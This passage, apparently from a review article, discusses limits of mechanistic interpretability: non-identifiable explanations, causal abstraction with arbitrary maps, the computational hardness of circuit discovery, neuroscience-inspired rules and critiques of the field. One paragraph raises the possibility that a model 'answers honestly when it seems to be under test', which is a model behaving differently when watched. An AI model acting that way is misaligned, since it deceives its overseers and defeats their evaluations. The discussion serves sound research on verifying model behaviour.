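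| A without B, or B without A | "A without B" = n₁ − n₃ | "B without A" = n₂ − n₃ | First + second |

Both mappings give the right value for every step on all four inputs, and both totals equal n₁ + n₂ − 2n₃. Interventions do not distinguish the two descriptions either, because each correctly predicts the answer when the researcher changes one of its steps and keeps the other fixed. Suppose only A is on. If the researcher changes "both" from 0 to 1 while keeping "A or B" at 1, the first description predicts "no", and the total is indeed 0. If the researcher instead changes "B without A" from 0 to 1 while keeping "A without B" at 1, the second description predicts "yes", and the total is 2.

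A stricter rule, that each step must have its own neurons, would exclude the second description because both of its steps need neuron 3. The first would still work, with neurons 1 and 2 for "A or B" and neuron 3 for "both". But the researcher chose this rule, and no measurement of the network shows that it is correct.

Other networks for the same task are less ambiguous. For example, a network could have one neuron that calculates A − B and another that calculates B − A, again with zero in place of negative results. Both neurons output zero when neither input is on and when both are on, so the layer does not distinguish those cases. "A or B" therefore cannot be one of the network's steps, and only the second description fits. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on the network and on the mappings that researchers accept.

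### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues looked for this ambiguity in a 2025 study of networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions. The researchers used two strategies common in work on larger models. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its components. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and search for a place in the network that carries it out.

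Neither strategy led to a unique answer. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match one network perfectly, and one algorithm could match several parts of it. *The Dead Salmons*, which has the same lead author, adds that some of these explanations were incompatible with one another and that even random networks had them.

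Redundancy is one source of the problem. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the output, two researchers can report different circuits that both work, though neither has described everything the network does.

*The Dead Salmons* attributes several familiar failures to non-identifiability, meaning that many explanations fit the data equally well. A small change in the data or settings can then lead researchers to a different explanation, much as autoencoders trained from different starting weights learned different features. Explanations that agree on all the texts tested can also disagree on new ones. The paper acknowledges that its argument is still partly an analogy, because interpretability researchers have not yet stated their questions as formal problems of statistical inference.

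### When any algorithm fits any network

Researchers who start with a candidate algorithm often test it by causal abstraction. They replace the activations thought to represent one step of the algorithm with those from another input, then check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of tests in which the answers match is called interchange intervention accuracy. In the exclusive-or example, both descriptions score 100%.

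To run the test, a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's steps and back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that every input produces a different pattern of activations in each layer, and that each layer has some pattern that leads to each possible output. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

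The map can work like a huge lookup table. It takes a pattern of activations, finds the input that produced it, and reports the value the algorithm would have at that step. After the researcher swaps this value for another, the map finds a pattern that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The map itself carries out the algorithm, so a perfect score gives no information about how the network reaches its answers.

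Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia language models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model must name the recipient. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But a complex map made the algorithm fit randomly initialized versions of all the models perfectly. For the largest model, the fit was near-perfect at every stage of training, although the model could not do the task until about step 3,000.

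*The Dead Salmons* says the paper proves a result about random networks, but the theorem assumes that the network solves the task. The evidence about random networks comes from these experiments.

In a second task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of activations, the step "the first pair matches" was easy to find in the first two layers and much harder to find in the third. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. A researcher could therefore locate the step in the early layers or in every layer, depending on the map.

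The theorem's conclusion no longer follows if only linear maps are allowed, and in the language models, linear maps scored higher as the models got better at the task. But this restriction is justified only if networks encode the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes do not. The restriction also does not guarantee a unique explanation, since both mappings in the exclusive-or example are linear.

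Another safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar material. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names. It did well on new sentences with those names but scored low on sentences with different names, apparently because it had memorized facts about particular names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new ones.

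### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even when a question has a definite answer, finding it may take too long. A network of 20 neurons has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets. A researcher testing 1,000 subsets a second could check them all in about 17 minutes. A network of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, far more than any computer could check.

A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. Three hundred numbers can be arranged in an enormous number of orders, but a computer sorts them almost instantly because it doesn't need to try each one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) investigates which questions about circuits have such shortcuts.

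One of their hard problems, deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that is sufficient for its output, is NP-complete. You can easily check a proposed circuit by removing everything else and running the network. But unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

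Some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding "gnostic neurons", named after Konorski's units, which are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another. A program only has to look at each neuron's activations once, so doubling the number of neurons doubles the work. Finding the smallest group of neurons that can do a job is harder than finding what a neuron responds to.

A program can also easily find a quasi-minimal circuit, one that works but contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Suppose the program removes 300 neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The network works at the start and fails at the end, so at some point removing a single neuron breaks it. The program can find such a point by testing the halfway stage and then repeatedly halving the remaining interval, which takes about nine tests. The circuit just before that point is quasi-minimal, but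 it may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, made a related argument about studying minds through their physical parts. They proved that a computational obstacle would remain even if many practical ones disappeared, and that accepting an approximate answer would not remove it.

### How much these results matter in practice

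The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues concern the worst case. A problem is hard in the worst case if no fast algorithm works on every network, even if most networks are easy. Training may produce networks with more orderly structure than the worst cases. The Pythia results give this idea some support, because simpler maps became sufficient as training went on.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six published circuits for whether they preserve the model's behaviour, how far they confine it to a small part of the model, and whether they contain unnecessary parts. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand came close to the ideal on all these tests, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. A circuit found in a trained model can therefore be informative without being the smallest possible. But a developer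 who wants assurance about one particular model gets no warning when a fast method that usually works fails on it.

Another reply is that several descriptions can be true at once. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation, which He and colleagues illustrate with a cash register in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). At the computational level, the machine adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might add digit by digit and carry the tens. At the implementation level, it uses gears or transistors. A complete explanation needs all three levels.

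This reply does not settle the exclusive-or example, where both descriptions are at the algorithmic level. One could accept both as equally good ways of dividing up the same calculation, since no input or intervention of the kind described above exposes an error in either. It is harder to accept two descriptions of a language model in this way, because nobody can test the model on every text. "The model answers honestly" and "the model answers honestly when it seems to be under test" may both fit every test result, but a developer cannot treat them as equivalent.

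*The Dead Salmons* proposes judging explanations by their use. An explanation is a simplified model of the network, and it is good if it correctly predicts the answers to a stated range of questions, including what will happen after an intervention. Two explanations that do this equally well are equally acceptable for that purpose. Researchers would have to state the range of questions in advance and report how uncertain their answers are. On this view, the honest and test-aware explanations differ in value once the questions cover texts that do not look like tests, so researchers have to find or create such texts.

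### Rules of inference from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had longer to think about what their findings prove, and several groups have tried to turn that experience into rules for studying AI models. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies stop once they have located a part that affects a behaviour. They recommend explanations at Marr's three levels and at a fourth level of basic operations, between the algorithm and the implementation.

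Their main example is recalling facts. At the computational level, the task is to complete a triple such as (France, capital, ?). One possible algorithm scores words by their association with the subject, with the relation and with the two together, then adds the scores and picks the word with the highest total. If we leave out the joint term, "France" might add 3 each to "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" might add 2 each to "Paris" and "London", so "Paris" has the highest total, 5. The basic operation could be looking up a value by its key, as in ROME, and the feed-forward layers could implement it.

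Spelling out the steps makes the explanation easier to refute. If the algorithm is right, removing the contribution of "capital" should leave "Paris" and "wine" tied, and "London" should no longer be a candidate. The claim that middle layers store facts makes no such prediction. Vilas and colleagues suggest that this kind of incomplete account may be why locating a fact was such a poor guide to where to edit it.

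They also ask for severe tests, which a false explanation would probably fail. Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps is not a severe test, because random networks pass it. Even with restricted maps, it needs a comparison with untrained models and rival algorithms.

Vilas and colleagues cite speech research as one precedent for working at several levels. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in processing speech, but they understood the role of each part better only after proposing the computational steps that speech requires. By contrast, projects to map the brain's connections in full detail did not produce the explanations of thought that some had hoped for. Vilas and colleagues apply the same lesson to AI researchers who hope to work upwards from neurons without a theory. These researchers still choose which parts to examine and which behaviours to test,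 so they rely on unstated assumptions.

He et al. similarly argue for combining levels of analysis, from behaviour and wiring to population codes and single neurons. One of their examples is deception. Here the approach separates the questions of what counts as deceiving someone, what steps are involved, and which parts carry out those steps, and a neuron label addresses only the last question.

Hu and colleagues thought that such frameworks still lacked a general procedure for getting from a particular finding to a claim about mechanism. They offer five principles, each of which blocks a different hasty conclusion:

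| Principle | Hasty conclusion |
|---|---|
| Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis | A neuron is selective, so neurons are the right unit |
| Separate information that is present from information in use | A probe can read it, so the model uses it |
| Separate causal relevance from causal role | Ablation changes the behaviour, so the part's function is known |
| Separate the roles of parts from their organization | The role of each part is known, so the mechanism is known |
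| Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit | The explanation fits this model, so it holds generally |

All five principles rest on a further one, that every result depends on how the researcher measured it. Hu and colleagues do not expect each study to apply all the principles or to follow them in order.

The fifth principle is the most relevant to identifiability. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training, tasks and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. In such a case, the algorithm is a better candidate for a general explanation than a list of neurons. A researcher could likewise train many exclusive-or networks from different starting weights. If most resembled the two-neuron network above, "A without B, or B without A" would be the better general account, although the original three-neuron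 network would be as ambiguous as before.

### Null models for networks of parts

Network neuroscience studies the brain as a graph of connected regions. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) argues that researchers who study circuits in transformers should adopt its tools, including its null models, which show what patterns to expect by chance. It lists eight ideas to transfer, each with a criterion for judging whether the transfer has failed, but reports no experiments on transformers.

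*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the null model. Artificial networks wired according to a connectome seemed to have an advantage over random networks that matched them only in overall statistics. The researchers then compared them with rewired networks that kept the number of connections into and out of every node. For example, if node 1 connects to node 2 and node 3 to node 4, rewiring can connect 1 to 4 and 3 to 2 instead. The advantage disappeared against five networks rewired this way, with three runs for each. It probably came from the number of connections at each node rather than the finer pattern of the wiring.

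The same error could affect circuits in language models. An attention head with many strong connections may appear in the circuits for many tasks only because most routes pass through it. Comparison with a null model that preserves the head's number of connections would show whether its presence in a particular circuit is surprising.

*Transformer Connectomics* (2026) has begun to apply such tools to attention heads. It adapts two measures from brain imaging, the strength of the connections between regions and the correlation between their activity, and reports that they recover known circuits as well as differences between families of models. Recovering known circuits is a useful first check, but nobody has yet shown that the methods work where the answer is unknown. Null models can also rule out only chance, and both descriptions of the exclusive-or network would pass a comparison with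 random wiring.

### Whether mechanistic explanation is a sound goal

Some critics think better rules will not make mechanistic interpretability succeed. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. A person can grasp perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, they say, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

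The argument is persuasive against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against an explanation that covers only one behaviour or deliberately leaves out details. For example, an engineer can usefully explain in a paragraph how a microprocessor adds two numbers, even though the paragraph doesn't contain enough detail to run a video game.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that compression keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases, where they expect many of the dangers to lie. This point is harder to answer. For example, "the network outputs yes if A or B is on" describes the exclusive-or network correctly for three of its four inputs. The description is wrong only when both are on, but that might be the one case that matters.

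Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the record of interpretability research. Google DeepMind spent months applying interpretability methods to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla to find a group of components involved in one task. The components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, the company announced that it was giving this kind of research lower priority, after sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should receive fewer resources.

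They prefer representation engineering, which involves finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening them. They justify working at this level by noting that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. Lashley drew a similar conclusion from his rats, and Hunter's objection applies here too, because specialized parts that can replace one another would produce the same result. Representation engineering also has an identifiability problem, since a direction that changes how honest a model sounds may work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. But a developer who only wants to control the model may not need to know which pathway is involved.

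Vilas and colleagues had already offered their framework as an answer to critics of mechanistic research. They accept that much of the work is incomplete but argue that a sketch with gaps is useful if later studies can fill them in, as they have for factual recall. In their account of neuroscience, advocates of radical bottom-up and top-down approaches promised too much, and researchers made progress by combining the two.

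Hu and colleagues defend mechanistic research as a science of discovery. Its findings about a model can accumulate if researchers are clear about what each one establishes. A model trained on scientific data, such as protein sequences, might also contain a mechanism that suggests a new hypothesis about proteins. Biologists would need to test that hypothesis without the model, because the model may have found a shortcut that has no counterpart in nature.

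The standard in this defence is lower than the one Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind. A hypothesis about proteins can be valuable even if it has only a modest chance of being right, because a laboratory will check it before anyone relies on it. An explanation of why a model is honest gets no such check if developers use it to decide that the model is safe to release.
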